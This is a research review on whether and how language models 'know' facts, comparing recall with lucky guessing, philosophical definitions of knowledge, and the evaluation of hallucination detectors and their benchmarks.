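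Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. In models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent, so it did more than add variety to the guesses. It also recovered far fewer of the facts that models did not encode (5% to 20%) than of the facts they did. This comparison is weaker evidence, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer the answer. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, thinking produced more occasional correct answers but made correct answers less consistent.

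A passage from Wikipedia often brought out facts that a plain question did not. This makes it more plausible that the right prompt could also reach the "hidden" knowledge from the previous section, as Calderon and colleagues suggest. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that hidden knowledge in models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and models of about that size encode much less than GPT-5 does. Gemma 3 12B, for example, encoded 64% of the facts in WikiProfile.

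### Errors that another prompt can correct

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, begin with a wrong answer and check whether the model can get the question right under other conditions. They reword the question, change the instructions or change how randomly the model samples its answer, without adding any information. This is their re-elicitation test, and it gives each wrong answer one of three labels:

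- **Semantic illusion:** the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never answers correctly, but under at least one condition it declines or says that it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer under every condition and never expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors and include only semantic illusions and confabulations. An error is confident if the model expresses no uncertainty in words, regardless of the probability it assigns to its answer.

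They applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with up to 30 paraphrases per question. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. Those labels agreed with the labels from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The instructions made a much bigger difference. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. So ten paraphrases give stable labels only for a fixed set of instructions.

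Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted output that was unfaithful to a source text, and 4% counted output that contradicted itself. The researchers surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, and 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. A detector's reported accuracy may therefore refer to quite different kinds of error from one paper to the next. (Kim and colleagues re-evaluated existing methods with their own labels, which the section on hallucination detectors covers.)

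### One question, four verdicts

The tests can disagree considerably. Suppose a model is asked which bassist formed Love and Money with three other musicians. It associates Bobby Paterson with the question to some extent, but it often answers with James Grant, the band's singer.

| Test | What the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single completion | Completes a sentence about the band's bassist with "Bobby Paterson" | Knows the fact |
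| Six answers to one neutral prompt | Says "Bobby Paterson" twice and "James Grant" four times | None, because the result is in between |
| Encoding and knowing | With the Wikipedia passage, is right 8 times out of 8. Without it, is right 3 times out of 8 on one direct question and at least 5 times on the other three questions. With thinking, is right at least 6 times on all four | Encodes the fact, but knows it only with thinking |
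| Re-elicitation | Says "James Grant" at first, then "Bobby Paterson" for 2 of 10 paraphrases | Hallucinates (semantic illusion) |

The same model could give all of these answers. Small changes in the answers would alter the verdicts again. If the model had happened to say "Bobby Paterson" when first asked, Kim and colleagues would not have labelled the answer as an error, however many paraphrases the model got wrong.

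### When one right answer is enough

The re-elicitation test can count a lucky guess as knowledge because a single right answer reclassifies a confabulation as a semantic illusion. If a model guesses independently with a 5% chance of being right each time, it has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. More attempts can lower the share of confabulations but never raise it, so Kim and colleagues treat that share as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompts can't reach.

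For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama answered 13%. Rates this low could reflect a weak association with the right answer, but for some questions they are no better than guessing. Simhi and colleagues ask, for example, which ocean contains the Java Trench, and picking one of the five oceans at random would be right 20% of the time. Most trivia questions have far more possible answers, so luck probably explains only a minority of these cases. Kim and colleagues also checked that, on average, the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable. This shows that the paraphrases weren't giving the answer away, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

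Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the graded answers to be right, so a model guessing at random will almost never pass their encoding test. A model could still pass by making educated guesses from the passage. The researchers chose facts meant to be hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of them, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. But a stronger model might infer more from the same passage.

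Researchers could measure this by running the test on facts that a model can't have learned. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a benchmark of 3,000 questions that they class as unknown based on subject matter, regardless of how a model answers. The questions about events after a model's training ended would suit this purpose, but those about invented people or things would not, because they have no right answer.

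### When every answer has to be right

Requiring success on every question creates the opposite problem, because each extra question gives the model another chance to fail. The contrast between encoding and knowing therefore depends partly on the number of questions. In the invented example below, a model has the same chance of passing every prompt, with or without a Wikipedia passage, and its results on different prompts are independent.

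| Facts | Chance of passing each prompt | Encoded (at least 1 of 2) | Known (all 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 95% | 99.8% | 81% |
| Rare | 85% | 97.8% | 52% |

Nearly every fact counts as encoded and many fewer count as known, even though the passage did not help. The gap between popular and rare facts is also small for encoding and large for knowing, much as it was for Gemini-3-Pro. The effect is smaller in real results, because results on the same fact are not independent, but it could still explain some of the reported difference between storing facts and recalling them. Comparing single-prompt pass rates with and without the passage would avoid the problem. The comparison between direct and reverse questions already avoids it, because the model had to pass two questions in each direction.

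The rule can also credit a model with knowledge it doesn't have. Calderon and colleagues sometimes add a detail to a reverse question so that it has only one answer. In one example, the model must name the film directed by Paola Cortellesi that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model that links Cortellesi with *There's Still Tomorrow* could answer correctly without knowing where the film premiered.

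Repeating a question in different words also doesn't expose a guess based on a consistent cue. A model could guess from Astrid Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden, and it could pass Simhi and colleagues' test with six right answers out of six because every wording contains her name. Choosing facts carefully can keep such cases rare, as Calderon and colleagues intended, but a correct guess still produces the same answers as recall.

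The same is true of false answers. Suppose a model says, however the question is worded, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago and Brenda Johnston in Portland. Kim and colleagues would label both answers confabulations, although only the first draws on a stored association.

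## Defining knowledge by how the answer was produced

Answers alone don't always show whether a model recalled or guessed, so a definition that separates the two has to refer to how the model produced each answer. Similarly, philosophers have long asked what a person needs, besides a true belief, to know something, and much of the discussion concerns beliefs that are true by luck.

### Beliefs that are true by luck

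Suppose William flips a coin, is sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain why true belief doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. The traditional account adds a third condition, so that a person knows that P if and only if:

- P is true
- the person believes that P
- the person is justified in believing that P

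Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but those reasons have nothing to do with why it is true.

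A language model could be right in a similar way. Suppose a model has stored the false information that Obama was born in Chicago. When someone asks which country he was born in, it answers "the United States" because Chicago is there. The model used stored information about Obama to reach this answer, but the answer is true only because Honolulu, where he was actually born, is also in the United States.

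Repairing the definition by ruling out beliefs inferred from a falsehood still lets in some beliefs that are true by luck. In a well-known case, Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but nearly any other "barn" on that road would have fooled him.

### Justification, reliability and virtue

On one philosophical view, whether a belief is justified depends on how well it fits the person's evidence. Researchers can test something similar in a language model by putting evidence in the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models answered confidently and accurately when the evidence was true and relevant, but inconsistently when it conflicted. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy. The drop in confidence departs from ideal reasoning, in which irrelevant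 evidence e does not change the probability of a hypothesis h, so P(h | e) = P(h).

When a model answers from memory, the prompt contains no evidence to examine. Researchers can ask the model to explain its answer, but a sound explanation doesn't justify a belief held for some other reason. The belief must be based on the reasons given, a link philosophers call the basing relation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) looked for this link in an experiment where a language model suggested ways to speed up programs and explained why they would work. The suggestions succeeded about 72% of the time, but the explanations fitted the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, the model expected a change to reduce cache misses (delays in fetching data), but the program sped up for a different reason.

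Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's successes were not based on its explanations. But the results would also fit a model that acted on a false explanation and was lucky, much as Smith was. The outputs would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require evidence about the model's internal computation.

Process reliabilism, another view of justification, does not require explanations. It counts a belief as justified if the process behind it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. This suits language models, since researchers can measure how often a process gives the right answer. But recall is not always more reliable than guessing. Guessing people's countries of birth from their names might work most of the time, in which case a reliabilist could accept that a model that guessed this way knows Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. Recall might often give the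 wrong birthplace for politicians if models tend to associate them with the cities where they made their careers. Whether a belief counts as justified also depends on how broadly the researcher describes the process, because recall could be reliable for people in general but unreliable for politicians.

Virtue epistemology comes closer to a definition based on mechanism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, one group of its supporters understands intellectual virtues as stable and reliable faculties, such as vision and memory. On their view, a person knows something only if they reach the truth through such a faculty. The philosopher Ernest Sosa calls a performance "apt" if it succeeds through competence rather than luck. Recalling a fact looks like a use of memory, unlike guessing. But memory is a virtue on this view only because it usually gets things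 right, so an answer doesn't count as knowledge just because it came from storage.

There is no consensus that any of these replies, or any other attempt to solve Gettier's challenge, has fully succeeded, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*. Interpretability researchers therefore can't take an agreed definition of knowledge from philosophy, but they can use its test cases.

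### Five definitions for language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. They count a model as believing a statement if it has high confidence in that statement compared with the alternatives. For instance, a model believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it is much more confident in "Berlin" than in other cities.

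Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. The respondents rated an informal version of each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, "agree" means 4 or 5 and "disagree" means 1 or 2. Where a cell has one figure, the paper gives only that one.

| Definition | What a model needs in order to know a statement | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
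|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The statement is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
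| Virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction | The model probably meets the true-belief conditions for the statement and for relevant statements that follow from it | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists. These results only weakly support defining a model's knowledge by its mechanism. The respondents were volunteers who rated statements about a scenario in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Someone could agree that human knowledge requires virtue without agreeing that recall is a virtue in a language model.

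In the same survey, 11% of the philosophers said that language models had knowledge at the time, and 54% said they did not. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups accepted that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). These opinions date from 2024 or earlier, so they concern much weaker models than today's.

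Fierro and colleagues showed that the definitions can give different results by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Under the true-belief definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its answers contradict each other. It counts as knowing this under the justification definition, because it gave a sound explanation when asked to reason step by step, and under the prediction definition, which tolerates an occasional mistake. The true-belief definition is very demanding here, since many people who know what a platypus is would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't.

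Fierro and colleagues give no verdict for the virtue definition, which is the hardest to test. They illustrate it with a case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A judge follows every proper procedure but convicts an innocent man, perhaps on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner with the real killer. The right man receives the sentence, but not because of the judge's good conduct.

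Fierro and colleagues suggest that interpretability could provide the missing test if researchers could distinguish a mechanism for recalling facts from one for guessing them. Some researchers already discard facts that a model can predict without an essential part of the question, since the model must then be guessing. Fierro and colleagues call this a step in the right direction but say it won't catch every guess. It could miss the Lindgren guess, for example, because the name that gives the model its cue is an essential part of the question.

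The recall test is also weaker than the definition it is meant to implement. Training doesn't reward truth as such, so a recalled association need not reflect any aim at the truth. Fierro and colleagues also describe a stricter test, in which researchers trace an answer to training text that states it and check that the model can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. For example, if a model answers that Obama was born in Chicago, the answer could pass the recall test because Obama is associated with Chicago. It should fail the stricter test, even before anyone checks whether it is true, because reliable texts that mention Obama and Chicago together don't say that he was born there.

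### Relabelling the same answers

The data from Cheang and colleagues show how much the choice of definition matters. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations. In the table, g is the number of correct answers that the model guessed.

| Rule | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the answer is true | 3,506 | 8,787 |
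| Recall: the answer draws on a stored association | 4,912 − g | 7,381 + g |
| Both: the answer is true and recalled | 3,506 − g | 8,787 + g |

Under the accuracy rule, the model knows 29% of the answers and fabricates the rest. If g is zero, the recall rule reclassifies the 1,406 associated hallucinations as known, which raises the share to 40%. For Mistral-7B, which had 3,354 correct answers and 1,284 associated hallucinations, the same change raises the share from 27% to 38%.

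But g is unknown, because Cheang and colleagues sorted only the false answers by mechanism. They set the threshold at the average shift for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it unless all of them shifted by exactly the same amount. If they had applied the threshold to correct answers too, they would have put the ones below it in the same class as guesses. If half fell below, g would be 1,753 and the recall rule would count 3,159 answers as known, fewer than the accuracy rule does.

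That figure would almost certainly exaggerate how often the model guessed correctly, because an answer just below the average is hardly a guess and the researchers chose questions that are hard to get right by luck. A lower threshold would give a more believable g, but it would also reclassify some unassociated hallucinations as associated, so the figure of 1,406 depends on the threshold too. Researchers could set the threshold independently by measuring the shifts for invented people, about whom the model can only guess.

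Lu and colleagues, who studied why models make up answers for some relations more than others, treat correct guesses in the opposite way. When they ask about invented subjects, they count any specific answer as a hallucination, even if it happens to be correct or is hedged, as in "I am not sure, but his name might be John". The rule makes sense here because the model should have nothing to recall.

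In practice the rule rarely affects a true answer, because most questions about invented subjects have no true answer. Lu and colleagues checked their 3,000 prompts against Wikipedia and Wikidata and found only five whose subject matched or closely resembled an existing name, such as "Captain Lake". For real subjects, they compare the model's answers with a database, so a lucky guess counts as correct. The study therefore grades a true guess differently depending on whether the researchers invented the subject so that the model would know nothing about it.

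### The case for a definition based on recall

A definition based on recall handles lucky guesses better than one based on accuracy. If a model gets Lindgren's birthplace right because of her name, that is little evidence that it would be right about someone with a Swedish-sounding name who was born in Finland. The philosopher Colin Radford described the reverse situation. Albert takes a history quiz and thinks he is guessing, but he gets the year of Queen Elizabeth's death and most of the other answers right. Radford argued that Albert knows the answer, because he must have learned these facts and never forgotten them. Other philosophers dispute this, but on Radford's view, as on a definition based on recall, the source of an answer matters more than how sure the person feels about it.

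Grouping answers by their cause can also help researchers correct them. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions that it had answered falsely. They used 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and added 1,000 that the model had answered correctly so that it would keep answering those. In a test on 200 other questions of each type, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

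So the training affected associated hallucinations and correct answers almost equally, as expected if the model learned to decline when it had little to recall. Some of the correct answers it stopped giving may have been lucky guesses, but Cheang and colleagues can't check this without splitting the correct answers by mechanism. When they trained the model on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. Errors from misleading associations therefore seem to need another remedy, and the researchers recommend checking answers against outside sources.

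These results are a good reason to classify false answers by mechanism, but not to call associated hallucinations knowledge. Associated hallucinations may share a cause with correct answers, but developers want to remove the hallucinations and keep the correct answers.

### The case against it

Knowledge normally implies truth, so a false answer that a model recalls is at most a belief. Supporters of a recall definition could reply that they use "knowledge" as a technical term for information a model has stored. But readers are likely to take the word in its ordinary sense, and a paper that reports how much a model "knows" could then mislead them about how often the model is right.

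For someone who uses a model, the truth of an answer usually matters more than its origin. There may be an everyday sense of "know" that requires only true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A teacher would normally count the students who answer "Vienna". A system that showed users only the answers that the recall rule counts as known would serve them badly. If g is zero, 1,406 of the 4,912 answers in the LLaMA-3-8B data (29%) would be false, and any correct guesses that the rule removed would raise this percentage. The figure depends on which questions the researchers chose, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary use, but it suggests that recall was not very reliable on these questions.

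The most practical objection is that researchers have no agreed test for recall. Saynova and colleagues use criteria that don't involve looking inside the model. The correct answer must be among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings of the question. The subject must also be popular on Wikipedia, and the answer must pass filters for shallow cues. One filter replaces the subject with a word such as "It" or "He" and checks whether the model still ranks the same answer in its top ten.

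Saynova and colleagues classed only 478 of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct completions as likely recall. Another 510 probably rested on shallow cues, and the remaining 221 fell in neither group. The researchers had only one wording of each fact, so they couldn't check whether the model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. Some of the 478 may therefore be guesses.

The filters can also err in both directions. They detect that a cue was available, but the model may have memorised the fact anyway, and they miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 consistent answers about invented subjects for which the filters found no cue. In one, it connected Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. As with other guesses based on a name, a test that blocks attention from the subject might classify this answer as recall, but it can't be recall by the criteria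 of Saynova and colleagues, because the model can't have memorised any facts about Nina.

Some evidence suggests that recall leaves its own internal traces. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention from the subject cut the probability of answers that Saynova and colleagues had classed as recall by about 80%, and that of unstable guesses by about 40%. They also trained a small classifier on the results of causal tracing to sort outputs into recall, reliance on shallow cues, unstable guesses and ordinary text that states no fact. It was right 72% to 78% of the time across three models, where chance is 25%. But all the recall examples concerned fairly popular subjects, while the examples of shallow cues concerned invented ones, so the classifier may have partly been detecting how familiar the subject was.

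Average causal-tracing results can hide how individual answers were produced. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shallow cues and unstable guesses in roughly equal parts, the average result looked like recall, although about two thirds of the answers were something else. An average therefore can't show that a model recalled a particular answer, and a definition of knowledge has to apply to particular answers.

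### Requiring both truth and recall

The combined rule excludes both the lucky guess about Lindgren and the false claim about Obama's birthplace, so it is closer to how most people use the word "know" than either rule alone.

This definition still doesn't exclude every kind of luck. The model that places Obama's birth in the United States because it associates his birth with Chicago still counts as knowing, since its true answer comes from a stored association. To exclude this case, researchers would have to check that the model recalled the right fact, not just some fact about the right person. Blocking attention from Obama's name wouldn't distinguish the two, because recalling either fact depends on the name. As in the case of Henry's barn, a model may also correctly recall one politician's birthplace when its associations would mislead it about most others, and examining that answer alone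 wouldn't show how lucky it was.

The combined rule also needs both a check against the facts and a test for recall, and a mistake in either can produce a wrong label. It groups very different answers together as "not known". In the LLaMA-3-8B data, this class would contain 1,406 false answers from misleading associations, 7,381 false answers with weaker links to the subject, and g true ones. Refusal training works well on only one of these groups, and withholding the true answers would make a system less useful.

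Researchers can avoid much of this by recording truth and mechanism as separate labels. A developer who wants to warn users about errors can then use the truth label, and someone who wants to understand or repair the errors can use both. Cheang and colleagues already have most of what this requires, but they would still need to apply their attention-blocking test to the 3,506 correct answers, with a threshold that doesn't come from those answers.

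## What hallucination detectors detect

Most researchers who build hallucination detectors record only whether each answer is true. Their work follows several papers whose titles suggest that models know when they are wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied how well models judge their own answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) tested whether such detectors still work on new datasets. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the detectors carried over to new datasets only a little better than one that used the model's output scores.

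More recent results range from almost perfect detection to chance, sometimes on the same benchmark. Much of the disagreement comes from the answers and labels researchers use, and less from the detectors.

### Training a detector on a model's own answers

A typical detector takes five steps to build:

1. Ask the model many questions whose answers are in a database, and keep its replies.
2. Compare each reply with the database and label it correct or false.
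3. Record the model's hidden state for each reply, at a chosen token and layer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. Test the classifier on replies that it was not fitted to.

The classifier is often a logistic regression:

- p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the answer is almost certainly false.

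If most of the false answers concern obscure people, a probe that measures obscurity will score well, whether or not it responds to falsehood.

### Scores for associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject, and for unassociated ones, which don't. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 false ones, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits of the data. They also tested signals that need no access to hidden states. The table gives AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B.

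| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In Mistral-7B, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

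A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would make a poor warning system. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced false alarms to 23%, but the probe caught only 43% of the hallucinations. For unassociated hallucinations, the probe caught 87% at the 0.5 threshold and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers.

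Wikipedia page views contain no information about the model's answer, yet they separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe that registered only how familiar the subject was could therefore do nearly as well as the best probe in the table, which scores 0.93. Page views are useless for detecting associated hallucinations, so the scores of 0.58 to 0.69 there are a better guide to how much information about truth the hidden states contain.

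The refusal training described in the previous section shows the same divide. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused 33% of new questions of that type and only 23.5% of questions of the unassociated type.

### How an average hides the weak results

Researchers usually report one AUROC for all false answers together. For a fixed detector and a fixed set of correct answers, this pooled score is a weighted mean:

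- pooled AUROC = s × AUROC(associated) + (1 − s) × AUROC(unassociated)

Here s is the share of false answers that are associated. The formula holds because AUROC compares a random false answer with a random correct one, and s is the probability that the false one is associated.

The next table applies the formula to scores of 0.69 and 0.93. The first three shares come from the LLaMA-3-8B data.

| False answers | Share associated | Pooled AUROC |
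|---|---|---|
| About the least popular subjects | 1% | 0.93 |
| All | 16% | 0.89 |
| About the most popular subjects | 29% | 0.86 |
| Invented case | 50% | 0.81 |

The 0.89 alone doesn't show that the detector performs poorly on one in six false answers. A researcher could also raise the score by adding questions about obscure people, without improving the detector.

These are illustrations, because the 0.69 and the 0.93 come from separate probes, each trained on one type of error. A single probe would probably do worse. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on both types, the AUROC for unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The scores for popular and unpopular subjects would also change if the correct answers came from the same popularity group as the false ones.

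### Confident errors and admitted uncertainty

Kim and colleagues used the labels from their re-elicitation test to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. A semantic illusion is an error the model can sometimes correct, expressed uncertainty is one where it sometimes admits doubt, and a confabulation is one where it is always confidently wrong. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. The table gives their average results under two labelling schemes, one of which included an instruction that told the model it could say "I don't know".

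| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Mean score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The methods gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. Individual methods differed widely from the average miss rates, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points.

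The detectors received only the original questions under both schemes, so the relabelling caused the miss rate for confabulations to rise from 34% to 50%. The invitation moved most confabulations into the "expressed uncertainty" group. The confabulations that remained were the 4% of errors that the model asserted even when it could easily have declined, and those are the errors that a user most needs a detector to catch.

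The relabelling also makes the high scores for expressed uncertainty look less like a failure. An error gets that label if the model expresses doubt under any of the tested instructions, so the original answer may have sounded confident. A detector that flags the error is useful to someone who didn't give the instruction that would have made the model hedge.

Kim and colleagues also grouped the uncertainty-based methods by the signal they use. Methods based on internal signals were the best at catching confabulations, and those based on the model's wording were the worst. The internal-signal methods also caught more confabulations than semantic illusions, however many paraphrases the researchers used for the labels. Both groups are small, with two methods that use wording and four that use internal signals, including one that uses both.

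This result may be compatible with the weak scores that Cheang and colleagues found for hidden states, because confabulations include both associated and unassociated hallucinations. Detectors that use internal signals could catch many of the unassociated ones, such as the claim that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, and still miss associated ones, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Classifying the same errors under both schemes would show whether this explains the difference.

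### Answers that the model did not write

Some papers from 2026 report much better detection from simple probes. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested logistic regression on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using three benchmarks. It reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of the 12 more elaborate designs they built for comparison did better. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, obtained AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 with linear probes on three models of similar size.

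In both studies, the answers came from the benchmarks. Aiersilan paired each question with a true answer and a false one, gave the model the question with one of the answers, and recorded the hidden state at the end. This tests whether the model's hidden states differ between true and false text. A detector in everyday use must instead find errors among answers that the model itself assigned enough probability to generate.

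The design also explains why methods that sample several answers did so badly in Aiersilan's comparison, with no AUROC above 0.541. These methods ask the model the question several times and measure how much its replies vary, ignoring the supplied answer. The true and false answers to a question therefore get nearly the same score, so the methods can't beat chance on such pairs, however well they work on a model's own answers. Aiersilan attributes the low scores to the protocol.

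Other features of Aiersilan's experiment favour the probes. Each reported score is from the best-performing layer. The benchmark with perfect scores has 400 items built from only 78 facts, so nearly every fact in the test set must also have appeared in training. On HaluEval, a benchmark of real and made-up answers, the model received a passage containing the relevant information, so it could compare the answer with the passage without recalling anything. The spread of attention in the first layer alone separated true from false answers on HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Little factual recall can have happened by that layer, so the texts themselves probably differ in some simple way.

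Lee and colleagues examined what their probes detect. They subtracted the average hidden state for true answers from the average for false ones. Removing this single direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance (0.499). Answer length explains little of the signal, since length alone scored at most 0.61. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along the direction also made the model less truthful on multiple-choice questions, so the direction has some influence on behaviour. But the directions for different benchmarks were almost at right angles (cosine similarity of about 0.12), which suggests that they don't reflect a single general signal of falsehood.

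In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues tested the direction they had found with supplied answers on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself for the same benchmark, TruthfulQA. The best probe had scored 0.943 on the supplied answers, but the direction scored 0.477 on the model's own 817 answers, slightly worse than guessing. A new probe trained on the model's own answers might still work, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to supplied answers. Still, the pilot is a good reason not to treat a score like 0.95 as an estimate of how often a deployed detector would be right.

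The phrase "a model's own hallucinations" can refer to false text that the model was told to write. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) told models to rewrite true sentences as plausible false ones, for example by changing a musician's country from Scotland to Ireland. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, then identified 58% of its false sentences when it reasoned step by step and 22% when it didn't. To check whether these sentences resembled natural errors, they hid the changed word and asked the model to fill the gap. It produced the same false word 3% of the time, compared with 0.8% expected by chance, so it would rarely have made these errors unprompted.

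### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested whether benchmark design accounts for many of the field's best results. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models, using six benchmarks. They write that in four of the benchmarks, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. To measure how much the text alone reveals, they built a baseline that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers without using anything from the model. This baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval.

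Their own detector, a probe on how hidden states change between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 on answers that the model generated freely.

The rerun is stronger evidence than the text baseline, which needs the reference answer. If that answer is in the prompt, a probe could make the same comparison, so a high score proves little. But Aiersilan gave the models only one answer at a time, so a probe couldn't make that comparison. The two studies also got very different results on HaluEval, where a probe on one layer's hidden state at the last token scored 0.54 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's evaluation and about 0.998 in Aiersilan's. The method was nearly the same, so the difference must come mostly from how the researchers presented the text and processed the hidden states.

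Results differ between the two benchmarks that Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely generated. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, two supervised probes scored 0.91, and they averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. This is the best evidence in the study that hidden states can reveal errors without an answer in the prompt. The evidence is less certain because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the text baseline. Its results list a score of 0.77 on HaluBench, while its discussion puts the baseline near 0.50 for such benchmarks.

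On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, the same probes scored 0.46 and 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method fell between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their own table lists one method at 0.39 and another at 0.78. Most methods did score low, but their description of RAGTruth as unsolved may be too strong.

### What counts as an error

Benchmarks also differ in what they label as a hallucination. RAGTruth labels a statement as a hallucination if the supplied documents don't support it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that a statement can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported but false. If the documents don't mention where Obama was born, "Honolulu" is a hallucination by RAGTruth's rule and a correct answer by the rule of Cheang and colleagues. A probe for factual errors could fail on RAGTruth simply because the labels are based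 on support from the documents rather than factual accuracy.

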